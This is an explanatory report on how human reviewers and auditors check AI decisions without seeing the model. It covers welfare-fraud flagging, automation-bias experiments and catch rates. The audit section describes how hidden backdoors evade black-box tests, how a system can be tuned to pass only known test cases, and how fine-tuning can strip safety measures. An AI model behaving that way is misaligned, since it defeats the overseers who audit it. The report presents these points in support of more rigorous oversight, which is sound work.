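# How groups of people can review AI decisions without access to the model

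## What do reviewers see, and what counts as a fault?

In human review of AI decisions, people check what an AI system has decided, or effectively decided, about individual cases, such as whether to pay a benefit, recall a patient after a scan or refuse an insurance claim. Reviewers can normally see the case and the system's output, but not the model's internals, meaning its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its computations and its training data. Some reviewers work alone, while others work in groups ranging from two radiologists reading the same scan to a standing board with members from outside the organisation.

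### A flagged benefit payment

People who apply for Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, can request an advance to cover bills until their first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, has used a machine-learning model to flag requests that might be fraudulent. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record of December 2025, describes the procedure. The model estimates the probability of fraud from live claim data. If the probability is high, an employee reviews all the available and relevant information before DWP pays any money, then approves or declines the request. Applicants who are refused can appeal or submit another request.

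The employee has the case file but not the probability. DWP leaves the risk rating out of the referral and doesn't tell the employee that a model made it. It also mixes in referrals from a control group, so any given request may have reached the employee by chance. DWP presents these measures as a guard against human bias, and they do remove one obvious danger, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence that it is wrong. But the employee also can't ask whether the score makes sense, because they don't know that one exists.

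Most reviewers get a little more than this. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, civil servants had to manually review people whom the system had marked as fraud risks, but had no information about why those people had received high scores, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). This is arguably the worst combination, because the reviewer sees an accusation without the grounds for it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in EU institutions, wants systems to supply both a confidence score and a clear rationale (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). Some reviewers also learn later how cases turned out, such as whether a claim was honest or a patient had cancer. Front-line employees often don't, and the outcomes go to a statistics team instead.

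It isn't clear whether the Advances model is still in use. In October 2026, a minister said that the department doesn't use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026), but that wording may not cover a model that sends payment requests to an ordinary decision-maker. The department has also been testing another model, which helps choose which existing claims to check for accuracy, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Staff make the decisions there too.

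### Why the internals stay out of sight

Many entries in DWP's transparency record read only "Withheld under FOI Act - S31", including those for the model's architecture, its training data and how often the department uses it. Section 31 is the law-enforcement exemption in Britain's freedom of information law, and the worry is that fraudsters would learn what to avoid. Outsiders who are shown withheld information may also be unable to publish it. The IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, examined complaints that the Advances model discriminated by nationality. DWP showed IMA staff classified information, but in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) the IMA could publish only that it had received assurances and found them satisfactory, which readers have to take on trust.

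Commercial secrecy is a separate obstacle. When an agency buys its model, the contract may leave the code and weights with the supplier, who treats them as trade secrets. (DWP can't give this reason, since its record lists no third party.) Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, contacted dozens of cities, but only Rotterdam gave them the model, source code and training data behind its welfare risk scores, and that took months of negotiation. Lack of skill is another obstacle. The journalists also observed that some agencies may not understand the systems they deploy, in which case access to the model would help their reviewers little.

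Full disclosure of a large model would not settle the matter even among experts, because a neural network may hold billions of learned numbers and nobody can read the reason for a decision from them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists this opacity among the things that make AI harder to oversee than earlier kinds of automation. Auditors sometimes negotiate more access, but ordinary reviewers have something close to black-box access, in which a person sees what goes in and what comes out. Often they have less than that, because they can't try their own inputs.

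### Four ways to be wrong

A case error is a wrong decision in one case, such as marking an honest request as fraud or letting a fraudulent one through. A single reviewer with the file can find such an error if the file contains the relevant fact. For example, the file will contain income records that contradict the declared income, but not hardship that the applicant never documented.

A systematic fault produces wrong or unfair decisions across many cases of the same kind, so a single file is of little use for detecting one. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of a year's requests, compared age groups. The model was 2.8 times as likely to refer a claimant aged 55 to 65 as one aged 35 to 44, yet those referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. Mistaken referrals per request were therefore more than 2.8 times as common in the older group. An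 employee reviewing one 60-year-old's request would see nothing odd and would approve it, and the money would arrive a day late (the median delay). The disparity would remain even if employees decided every such request correctly.

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that it would retrain the model. Its evidence has two weaknesses. DWP counted a referral as correct if the employee went on to refuse the payment, which assumes the employee's decision was free of mistakes and prejudice. It also had enough data on only one legally protected characteristic, age.

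Nationality, which isn't a protected characteristic in itself, is harder to judge. The model was 2.27 times as likely to refer non-UK nationals, and those referrals held up about as often as the ones for UK nationals. This could mean that the model found more fraud among their requests, or that the employees were also more inclined to suspect non-UK nationals. The IMA's assurance that nationality is not a risk factor in the model doesn't show which explanation is right, because other claim details can correlate closely with nationality.

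The third kind of fault is drift, a loss of accuracy after deployment as the world changes and the model doesn't. Drift is likely in fraud detection because people who commit fraud change their methods. DWP's policy is to retrain when performance drops significantly. A system that keeps learning can also get worse as it changes. Amnesty International described the Dutch system as adapting with experience and increasingly flagging non-Dutch nationals. A reviewer can't identify drift from one wrong decision, because the model may always have made that kind of mistake. Identifying drift requires a comparison over time.

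Finally, a decision can follow a rule correctly and still be at fault because the rule is wrong. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades based on each school's past performance, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. A gifted student at a school with poor past results could lose a grade with the algorithm working as designed. The same kind of fault can occur without AI. The Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* describes how officials who followed flawed guidance wrongly recorded 26,000 carers as having received too much carer's allowance.

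A single case can sometimes expose a wrong rule, and more easily than it can expose drift, because one absurd result may be enough to make someone doubt the rule. But the reviewer has to ask whether the outcome is right, because a reviewer whose job is to check whether the system followed its guidance will pass the case.

### Before, during and after

Review can happen before a decision takes effect, while the system runs, or after it has done harm. The Advances procedure includes all three. The employee checks the decision before payment. The fairness assessment examines thousands of decisions at once while the system is running, and its findings lead to retraining rather than a different answer for any one claimant. Appeals come after a decision has taken effect.

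When review comes late, mistakes take longer to correct and may already have harmed people. To correct the carers' cases, the department has to go through 200,000 files, and the Public Accounts Committee heard that finding everyone affected would take around two years. Some of them had already faced demands for debts they did not owe. Early review has a downside too, usually delay, but in the Advances case the delay was one day.

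Sources divide oversight in slightly different ways. EDPS separates design, real-time monitoring and audits after the decision. It regards real-time oversight as the most consequential because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people look at aggregate data and redesign or retrain the system. They add a compliance layer, whose staff enforce laws and contracts. Under their scheme, a hospital might have a radiologist correct one patient's report while someone else watches for drift across all reports.

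Reviewers also differ in how much they can do. A "human in the loop" takes an active part in the system's operation, while a "human on the loop" supervises and steps in only when necessary. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) finds these terms too coarse and distinguishes three roles. In the first, a person can only halt the process. In the second, the person receives the machine's work and makes the final choice. In the third, the person goes back and forth with the machine throughout. The DWP employee has the second role, with a real choice to make but only at the end.

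"Before a decision takes effect" is ambiguous, because a risk score can affect people before their case is decided, even when an official makes the final decision. At the Swedish social insurance agency, a high enough score automatically triggered an investigation, Computer Weekly reported. In British councils that score benefit applicants, a higher score can mean handing over original documents, follow-up calls and home visits, according to Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group.

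### Forms of group review

An organisation can arrange multiple reviewers in several ways. In paired review, two people judge the same case, usually separately, and a disagreement prompts further review. In tie-break review, a second person judges the case only when the first person and the AI disagree, which saves labour. Breast screening uses a step called arbitration, in which readers settle whether to recall a patient after an initial disagreement or an initial decision to recall. A panel is three or more people who judge the same case and then vote or confer.

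In sampled checks, reviewers examine a random share of decisions, including ones that nobody has questioned. DWP does this with requests that its model rated low-risk, which lets it find fraud that the model missed. An employee who saw only high-risk requests would never see that fraud.

A review body is a standing committee or board that examines a system or its decisions, often with members from outside the organisation. Ofqual's External Advisory Group was one, but it had no power to change how the regulator applied its algorithm. These forms of review can be combined, and the reviewers can have different expertise. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one person monitoring a medical system's technical functions in aggregate while clinicians judge its individual outputs.

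### Catches and false alarms

To compare any of these arrangements one needs two numbers. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI decisions that review flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct AI decisions that review wrongly flags. (A flag here is the reviewer's objection to the machine's decision, not the machine's suspicion of a claimant.)

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions and 200 of them are wrong. A reviewer checks them all and flags 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones.

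| | AI decision wrong | AI decision right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags it | 120 | 980 | 1,100 |
| Reviewer lets it through | 80 | 8,820 | 8,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The reviewer catches 120 errors, lets 80 through and raises 980 false alarms. The share of flags that point to a real error is

$$\frac{0.60 \times 200}{0.60 \times 200 + 0.10 \times 9{,}800} = \frac{120}{1{,}100} \approx 11\%$$

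If 200 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, a reviewer who flags 60% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the correct ones will flag 120 wrong decisions and 980 correct ones. About eight out of nine flags will be mistaken, because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. If 1,000 of the decisions were wrong, the same reviewer would flag 600 wrong decisions and 900 correct ones, and 40% of the flags would be right.

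The number of wrong decisions therefore depends on what happens after a flag. If each flag automatically reversed the AI's decision, the reviewer would fix 120 errors and create 980 new ones, raising the total from 200 wrong decisions to 1,060. If each flag instead sent the case to someone who decided it correctly, the total would fall to 80, but 1,100 cases would need a second look.

In practice, the organisation doesn't know the figure of 200. It has to wait for outcomes, carefully re-examine a sample, or use seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases to see whether reviewers notice them. Published figures tend to fill only one cell of the table. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that DWP's permanent secretary told MPs that staff had rejected around 7,000 high-risk advance requests over three years. The department withholds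 the number of requests the model referred, so outsiders can't work out what share of them staff rejected, let alone how many of the staff's judgements were right.

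## How often does a single reviewer catch a wrong AI decision?

In the few experiments that allow a direct count, a person working alone catches between half and two thirds of an AI system's wrong answers. A group has to beat that baseline, but it is uncertain because people in the experiments saw far more errors than they would at work, and reviewers probably catch a smaller share when errors are rare. The same reviewers also reject some of the AI's correct answers, which can do more harm than catching the wrong ones does good.

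### Two opposite failures

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two forms of automation bias, omission errors and commission errors. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when an official pays a fraudulent claim that the model rated as safe. In a commission error, a person follows the system's wrong advice despite contrary evidence, as when an official refuses an honest claimant because of a fraud flag.

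Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and overrule a right answer, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the two mistakes among 1,592 members of the American public and a group of cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected right advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice, and the cadets were no more willing than the public to accept right advice.

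The 9% appears to be a share of the whole sample (143 of 1,592), not of the wrong recommendations alone, so it is less reassuring than it looks. If an adviser is mostly right, that share stays low even when people follow all its mistakes. The experiment also tested only commission errors.

Radiologists can make the second kind of mistake too. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that seeing an AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's view and their own as independent evidence, which is a mistake when both come largely from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can correct these habits, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist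 with AI help.

When a reviewer lets a wrong answer through, automation bias isn't always the reason, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake alone. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore counts acceptance only where the person disagreed with the AI at first, or would probably have disagreed. Suppose that 40 of 100 people working without the AI would reject a particular wrong answer, but only 10 of 100 reject it once they have seen it. The acceptance rate is

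$$\frac{40 - 10}{40} = 75\%$$

The catch rate in this example is 10%. If reviewers stopped deferring to the AI entirely, the rate would rise only to 40%, and a higher rate would require people who are better at the task.

### Counting the misses

One of the earliest counts comes from a 2004 mammography study cited in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020). Experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases, so they caught 52% to 67% of the errors.

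The figure is similar for a much easier task. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong recommendations whenever a sample was 60% dark and 40% light. People without the AI misclassified 4% of those samples. People with the AI misclassified 35%, or 32% if they had received information about the risk of AI error, so most of their errors came from the advice rather than the difficulty of the samples. When the proportions were reversed, the AI's advice was right, and people with the AI misclassified 3% to 5% of samples, compared with 13% for people without it.

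The warning made little difference while the AI was misleading people, but it seems to have had some effect later. In the second phase of the experiment, warned participants misclassified 15% of the 60/40 samples and unwarned participants 24%. The group that never had the AI misclassified 6%.

Many studies report a change in accuracy instead of a catch rate. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people read radiographic examinations before and after seeing an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 where it was wrong. Students gained about as much from correct feedback (13.0 points) but lost twice as much from wrong feedback (9.6). Such feedback improves readings overall as long as the AI is usually right, but it's worrying for a hospital that relies on its staff to catch the AI's mistakes, because it made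 people less accurate on the cases where the AI was wrong.

Publications in 2026 still repeat a pooled estimate that wrong advice from clinical decision-support software raises the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. Ethical Psychology (2026), a blog, takes it from a review of 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and human–computer interaction. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, attributes it to a 2017 review and says it rests on a limited body of medical research, with tasks such as reading electrocardiograms and administering drugs. The estimate therefore doesn't cover pilots or benefit officials, and the studies behind it predate today's AI systems. The increase is relative, so if clinicians would get 20 of 100 cases wrong unaided, wrong advice would raise that to about 25. The estimate measures how much wrong advice worsens decisions that people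 would otherwise make alone, so we can't calculate a catch rate from it.

### An AI that gets worse while people use it

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes the design and main results of a randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI to help them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, the researchers deliberately made the audio and visual cues conflict, which should have alerted the physicians that something was wrong.

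The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58% in the last block. Neely gives no accuracy for the two middle steps. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so a physician could be right only by rejecting its answer, and the 58% is therefore roughly a catch rate.

If the 81% figure comes from the first block, the physicians did worse there than the AI, which was right 90% of the time. They must then have overruled correct answers in at least 9% of all cases, or a tenth of the AI's correct answers, and in more if they also fixed some of its mistakes. That would mean they trusted the AI too little when it was good, in the same experiment where they trusted it too much when it was useless.

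Only 12.5% of them, which would be six of the 48, volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly. An organisation that expects its reviewers to report model drift would have heard from about one in eight of them, even though the decline here was much steeper than most real ones.

One group had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing. This did not improve their performance overall, and in the last block they scored 52%, compared with 65% for the physicians who saw the AI's answer first. With so few participants, I'm reluctant to conclude that judging first is harmful, but the result doesn't support the idea that it reliably helps.

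Neely lists other limits of the study: it tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory task, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the paper describes its evidence as initial. Neely still doubts that a claims assessor approving an agent's output fifty times a day would do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment.

### The same wrong grade with two labels

Part of the problem may be that reviewers know a machine made the decision. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this by changing only who was said to have made a mistake. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student exercise with five answers, each already marked as correct or incorrect, and a grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was too harsh in one version, which had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient in the other, which had one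 correct answer and deserved a 2. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to either a colleague or an AI grading system, then asked each teacher what grade the work deserved.

The outcome measure is the "grading fairness gap":

$$\text{gap} = |\text{teacher's grade} - \text{fair grade}|$$

A teacher who leaves the 5 in place has a gap of 3, and one who restores the fair grade has a gap of 0. The gap is a distance in grade points, so a grade that is one point too high counts the same as a grade that is one point too low. Despite its name, the gap doesn't compare groups of students.

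When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought an AI had given it. The average gap was 1.59 points under the AI label and 1.39 under the colleague label, a raw difference of about 14%. The headline figure of 22% comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' characteristics, where the difference is 0.30 points. With fewer adjustments, the difference is 0.26 points and still statistically significant.

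When the grade was too lenient, the gaps were 1.93 when it was labelled as a colleague's and 1.81 when it was labelled as the AI's, a difference that could easily be chance. Teachers corrected less of the lenient error than of the harsh one. The paper's statement that they corrected lenient mistakes "equally well" compares only the two labels.

Accepting the 5 would have left a gap of 3. The teachers' average gap was about 1.5, so on average they removed only about half of the harsh error, even with a list of the right and wrong answers in front of them. We can't tell from this average how many teachers caught the error, because they could all have chosen a score about halfway between 5 and 8, or half could have restored the 8 while the others left the 5 alone.

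It is less clear why the label mattered. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou attributes this to people reading strictness in an AI as competence. In the paper's statistical analysis, the teachers' views of the grader's ability account for about 73% of the effect. Yet teachers rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's in both scenarios, which fits poorly with that explanation, and they gave these ratings only after choosing a grade. If the pattern carries over to other decisions, wrongful refusals by an AI would be harder to correct than the same refusals by a colleague.

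### Why reviewers miss rare errors

The direct counts so far are these:

| Task | Reviewers | Share of wrong answers caught | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mammograms | Experienced physicians | 52–67% | *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* |
| Classifying heart sounds, AI always wrong | Physicians, some in training | About 58% | Neely |
| Classifying dark and light cells | Experiment participants | 65–68% | *Warning people about the risk of AI error* |

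At work, perhaps 2 in 100 of an AI's decisions are wrong. Signal detection theory, a standard way to model such judgements, explains why the catch rate should then fall even if the reviewer is just as skilled and just as careful. Each case gives the reviewer some degree of suspicion. Wrong decisions arouse more suspicion on average than right ones, but the two overlap, so the reviewer needs a threshold above which to flag. If $p$ is the share of decisions that are wrong, the reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible should flag a case when

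$$\frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{right})} > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

As errors become rarer, the right-hand side grows and the reviewer needs stronger evidence before objecting. Take a reviewer whose suspicion follows a bell curve for both kinds of decision, with the two averages two standard deviations apart, and let misses and false alarms cost the same:

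| Share of AI decisions that are wrong | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 2% |
| 2% | 17% | 0.2% |

The reviewer's ability to tell right decisions from wrong ones is the same in every row. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at 2% gives a catch rate of 58% and a false-alarm rate of about 4%. An organisation can therefore raise the catch rate by telling reviewers that misses are serious, but it will have to handle more false alarms.

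People don't calculate thresholds like this, but they do seem to respond to how common errors are. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, participants decided with an AI's help whether two photographs showed the same person. When mismatched pairs were less common, participants developed a response bias, meaning they leaned towards one answer regardless of the pair. This is only indirect evidence, because a mismatched pair isn't an AI error. Participants with the AI's help did no better than the AI alone, and telling them how accurate it was didn't help.

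Trust may add to the effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people may follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of an error or because they believe the system's judgement is better than their own. A long run of correct answers gives a reviewer good reason to believe that, which becomes a problem if the AI gets worse. In the heart-sound study, errors went from rare to universal, and most physicians did not notice. Reviewers who get no feedback on how cases turned out have little to prompt them to change their threshold.

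### How much reviewers differ

An average catch rate hides large differences between people. *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) examined how closely people's judgements of facial similarity match those of face-recognition software. According to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), nearly 4,000 participants took a standard face-recognition test, and their scores varied widely. The best scorers, sometimes called super-recognisers, were much more likely to judge facial similarity as the algorithms did.

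Software commonly proposes a match, which a person then confirms. The software performs about as well as the higher-scoring people, so an average reviewer may be worse at the task than the software. Dobolyi advises measuring how well each person performs, as one would with a model.

The study measures agreement with algorithms, though, not how often people catch a false match. Skilled people could agree with the software because both are usually right, and they might still be the best at spotting its mistakes, or they might make some of the same ones. The study also compared six commercial and open-source systems and found that agreement sometimes differed between Black and white faces, in ways that varied by system. A reviewer who works well with one product may therefore work less well with its replacement.

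Reviewers need to be tested even when they are chosen for their profession or qualifications. Expertise sometimes protects people from being misled. In an experiment with nearly 800 people, described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a dermatology AI's fluent explanations cut laypeople's accuracy by about 21% when the AI was wrong, but physicians did not show the same pattern. In the grading experiment, however, the AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, and no clear effect on those who were older, had only a bachelor's degree or were less confident. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because the estimates for some of the groups overlap, but the results give no reason to think that teachers who are confident with technology make better reviewers.

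### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and argued that they rest on an untested assumption. He concluded that "the vast majority of research" shows people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies call for.

Much of Green's evidence comes from policing and courts, where mistakes matter more than in a laboratory. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a facial-recognition match that was clearly wrong. American judges make the opposite mistake by often overriding risk assessments that recommend release. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Training and explicit instructions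 to verify the system don't eliminate automation bias, and Green found that explanations of the algorithm's output don't help either.

Green also argues that oversight can do harm even when the reviewer does nothing wrong, because it makes a poor system look safe and shifts blame onto junior staff. After the Detroit arrest, the police chief blamed the investigation and not the software, although he had acknowledged that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm publicly before they adopt it.

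The finding that people's overrides usually make decisions worse, to which Green gives great weight, doesn't by itself show that people are bad at spotting errors. When an AI is rarely wrong, most overrides will be mistaken even if the reviewer is fairly good, as in the earlier example of 10,000 decisions. Green also mentions an exception from a real workplace, where staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

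The studies of 2025 and 2026 mostly support his pessimism about people accepting wrong answers, but their results vary. In the West Point comparison, over-rejection was the more common failure, at least on that task. In the grading experiment, an AI label weakened correction only when the error was harsh. In the radiography results, people gained more from right advice than they lost from wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says the size of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, so a catch rate from one workplace is a poor guide to another.

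The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only psychological bias the act names, according to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Awareness may not help much in the moment, since information about the risk of error reduced mistakes on the misleading cell samples only from 35% to 32%. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the duty will be hard to enforce, because proving that a reviewer deferred too much requires knowing the right decision, and for many decisions nobody knows it.

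## How much do reviewers lose by not seeing inside the model?

Reviewers lose little when a wrong decision contradicts the facts of the case, because they can check the decision against those facts. They lose much more when a fault appears only with inputs that nobody has tried, or when someone needs assurance that a fault is absent. Explanations of the AI's decisions may not make up for this loss, because in experiments they have often made people more willing to accept an AI's answers without making them better at spotting the wrong ones.

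### Four levels of access

Some reviewers see only the system's outputs for real cases. Others can also submit inputs of their own, such as a copy of a file with one detail changed. Documents and logs add the training data, the code, the results of the developer's own tests and a record of past decisions. Access to the model internals lets specialists study the weights and computations directly. For a lender's AI system, the levels compare as follows:

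| Access | A fault it can reveal | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | A refusal for low income when the payslips show enough | A refusal that a different address would have reversed |
| Trying one's own inputs | An address that changes the answer | A failure that only a rare combination of facts sets off |
| Documents and logs | Training data that leave out a group of applicants | A harmful pattern that the model learned from data that looked sound |
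| Model internals | An association that ordinary tests didn't bring out | A false income figure in the file |

A lower row doesn't necessarily include the benefits of the rows above it. Someone with a complete copy of the weights may still know nothing about where the training data came from.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the freedom to design inputs, submit them and study the results. Reviewers who can't try their own inputs have less than black-box access, which the paper's title describes as insufficient for rigorous audits.

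### The argument for looking inside

Casper and colleagues write about auditors, outside specialists who examine a whole system. As far as the public knew at the start of 2024, developers who let auditors test their most advanced models had given them only black-box access and limited documents.

A model has far too many possible inputs for auditors to try them all, so they choose the ones they expect to cause trouble. They can easily miss a backdoor, for example, which is a hidden change in the model's behaviour triggered by a particular input, because they have no reason to try that input unless they already know it.

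Tests can reveal a model's failures, but even a thousand good answers don't prove that it has none. Casper and colleagues think that access to the model's internals can provide some of the missing evidence. Their example is a chatbot that might pander to its users by answering liberals and conservatives differently. Without the internals, an auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With them, the auditor can try to train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into groups, to detect the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier can't do it, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics, although the classifier may have been too weak to find the information. Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models is an unsolved problem.

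Test results can also mislead. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even if its underlying reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the test in advance can change the system's answers on only the test cases.

Even an accurate black-box test may not help anyone repair the fault it finds, because the main remedy it allows is to train the model on the examples that went wrong, which can leave the cause in place. From outside, an auditor also can't tell the model's own behavior from the effect of a filter that screens its answers, so a well-behaved system might contain a badly behaved model. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safety measures in large language models by training them further on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor allowed to do the same could find abilities that the developer had only suppressed.

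Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, and that close scrutiny requires access to both the model's internals and documents. They fear that weak audits will give the public false confidence. To limit the risk of leaks, they suggest that auditors run their analyses on the developer's servers without copying the weights, or work on site under confidentiality agreements, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.

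### What the facts of a case can show

Reviewers can show that a decision is wrong without knowing what happened inside the model. If the system refused a loan because it recorded the applicant's monthly income as £320, and a payslip shows £3,200, the reviewer can prove the error without seeing the model's weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box tests work the same way for any type of model and that their results reflect how the system would behave in practice. But it treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than one might expect.

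Independent facts also help people judge an AI adviser over time. In four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted their reliance to the adviser's quality only when they received the correct answers afterwards. Without those answers, an AI that had been wrong on every earlier question was as persuasive as one that had always been right. This supports the reply, but it also shows how much reviewers depend on someone supplying the facts. When a loan is refused, nobody learns the decisive fact of whether the applicant would have repaid.

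Which side is right depends on the fault. Independent facts are enough to catch errors in individual cases that the case file can reveal, and sometimes a wrong rule that produces an absurd result. Casper and colleagues are right about hidden triggers, suppressed abilities and any claim that a fault is absent. Reviewers can detect unfair treatment of a group by comparing many decisions, but they may need documents or the model's internals to find the cause.

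### Changing one fact in a loan file

Reviewers who can submit their own inputs can run another check without seeing inside the model. In a hypothetical case, a lender's AI scores applications from 0 to 100 and refuses any below 60. An applicant earns £32,000, owes £6,000 and has lived in postcode district A for a year. The system gives her 54 and refuses the loan.

The reviewer first resubmits the file unchanged, because some AI systems give different answers to the same input. The score is 54 again. The reviewer then changes the postcode to district B, leaves everything else alone and resubmits. This time the score is 63. If $f(x)$ is the score for the original file and $f(x')$ is the score for the altered copy, the effect of the change is

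$$f(x') - f(x) = 63 - 54 = 9$$

Changing the postcode turned the refusal into an approval. The reviewer doesn't know how the model uses the postcode, but can put the refusal on hold and ask the lender to justify it. The lender has to provide a test copy of the system for this, so that the trial doesn't count as a real application. The copy should also show the score, because a reviewer who sees only "approve" or "refuse" would miss a rise from 40 to 49 that didn't change the decision.

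A difference of zero is harder to interpret. If the model deducts 9 points for district A only when an applicant has lived there for less than two years, the same test on a ten-year resident's file will show no difference. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because a file with 20 yes-or-no facts allows 20 single changes, 190 changes of two facts at once, and more than a million combinations in all.

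The reviewer may also change the wrong fact. For example, the model might ignore nationality but penalise a short British credit history, which recent immigrants tend to have. A test that changed only nationality would find no effect, even though immigrants were losing points. The test is therefore better at showing that a fact matters than at ruling it out. Changing several facts together can produce a file that no real person could have, such as a 22-year-old with 15 years in the same job. Casper and colleagues warn that many black-box methods of this kind don't reliably identify which features cause a decision.

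### A visible model and an odd apartment

It seems natural to expect that people who could see a model's workings would catch more of its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone who had the model saw the same predictions for the same apartments. Some participants also saw how the model calculated each price, while others saw only the result. In the simplest version, the calculation in dollars was

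$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

Transparency should help most with a model this simple, since anyone can follow it. The model's weakness is how heavily it weights bathrooms. The researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula prices it at about $1.5 million. With one bathroom, the price would be $816,000.

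In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-factor calculation were better at guessing what the model would predict. They didn't follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have improved their estimates. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the calculation stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't (p = 0.003, so a gap this large would rarely arise by chance). The second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

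That apartment was imaginary, so it had no true price. A real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms had sold for $649,000, and the simpler model predicted $1.19 million. People without a model estimated the price better than people with one, and among those with the model, seeing its workings made estimates worse. The evidence from this apartment is less clear, though, because seeing the workings did not significantly change how far people's estimates were from the model's prediction.

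Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and transparency did no detectable harm. In the fourth, half of the 800 participants saw a red message when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the workings again stayed closer to the inflated prices when there was no message, but there was no significant difference when there was one. A similar warning might help reviewers at work, but someone or something has to recognise the unusual case first.

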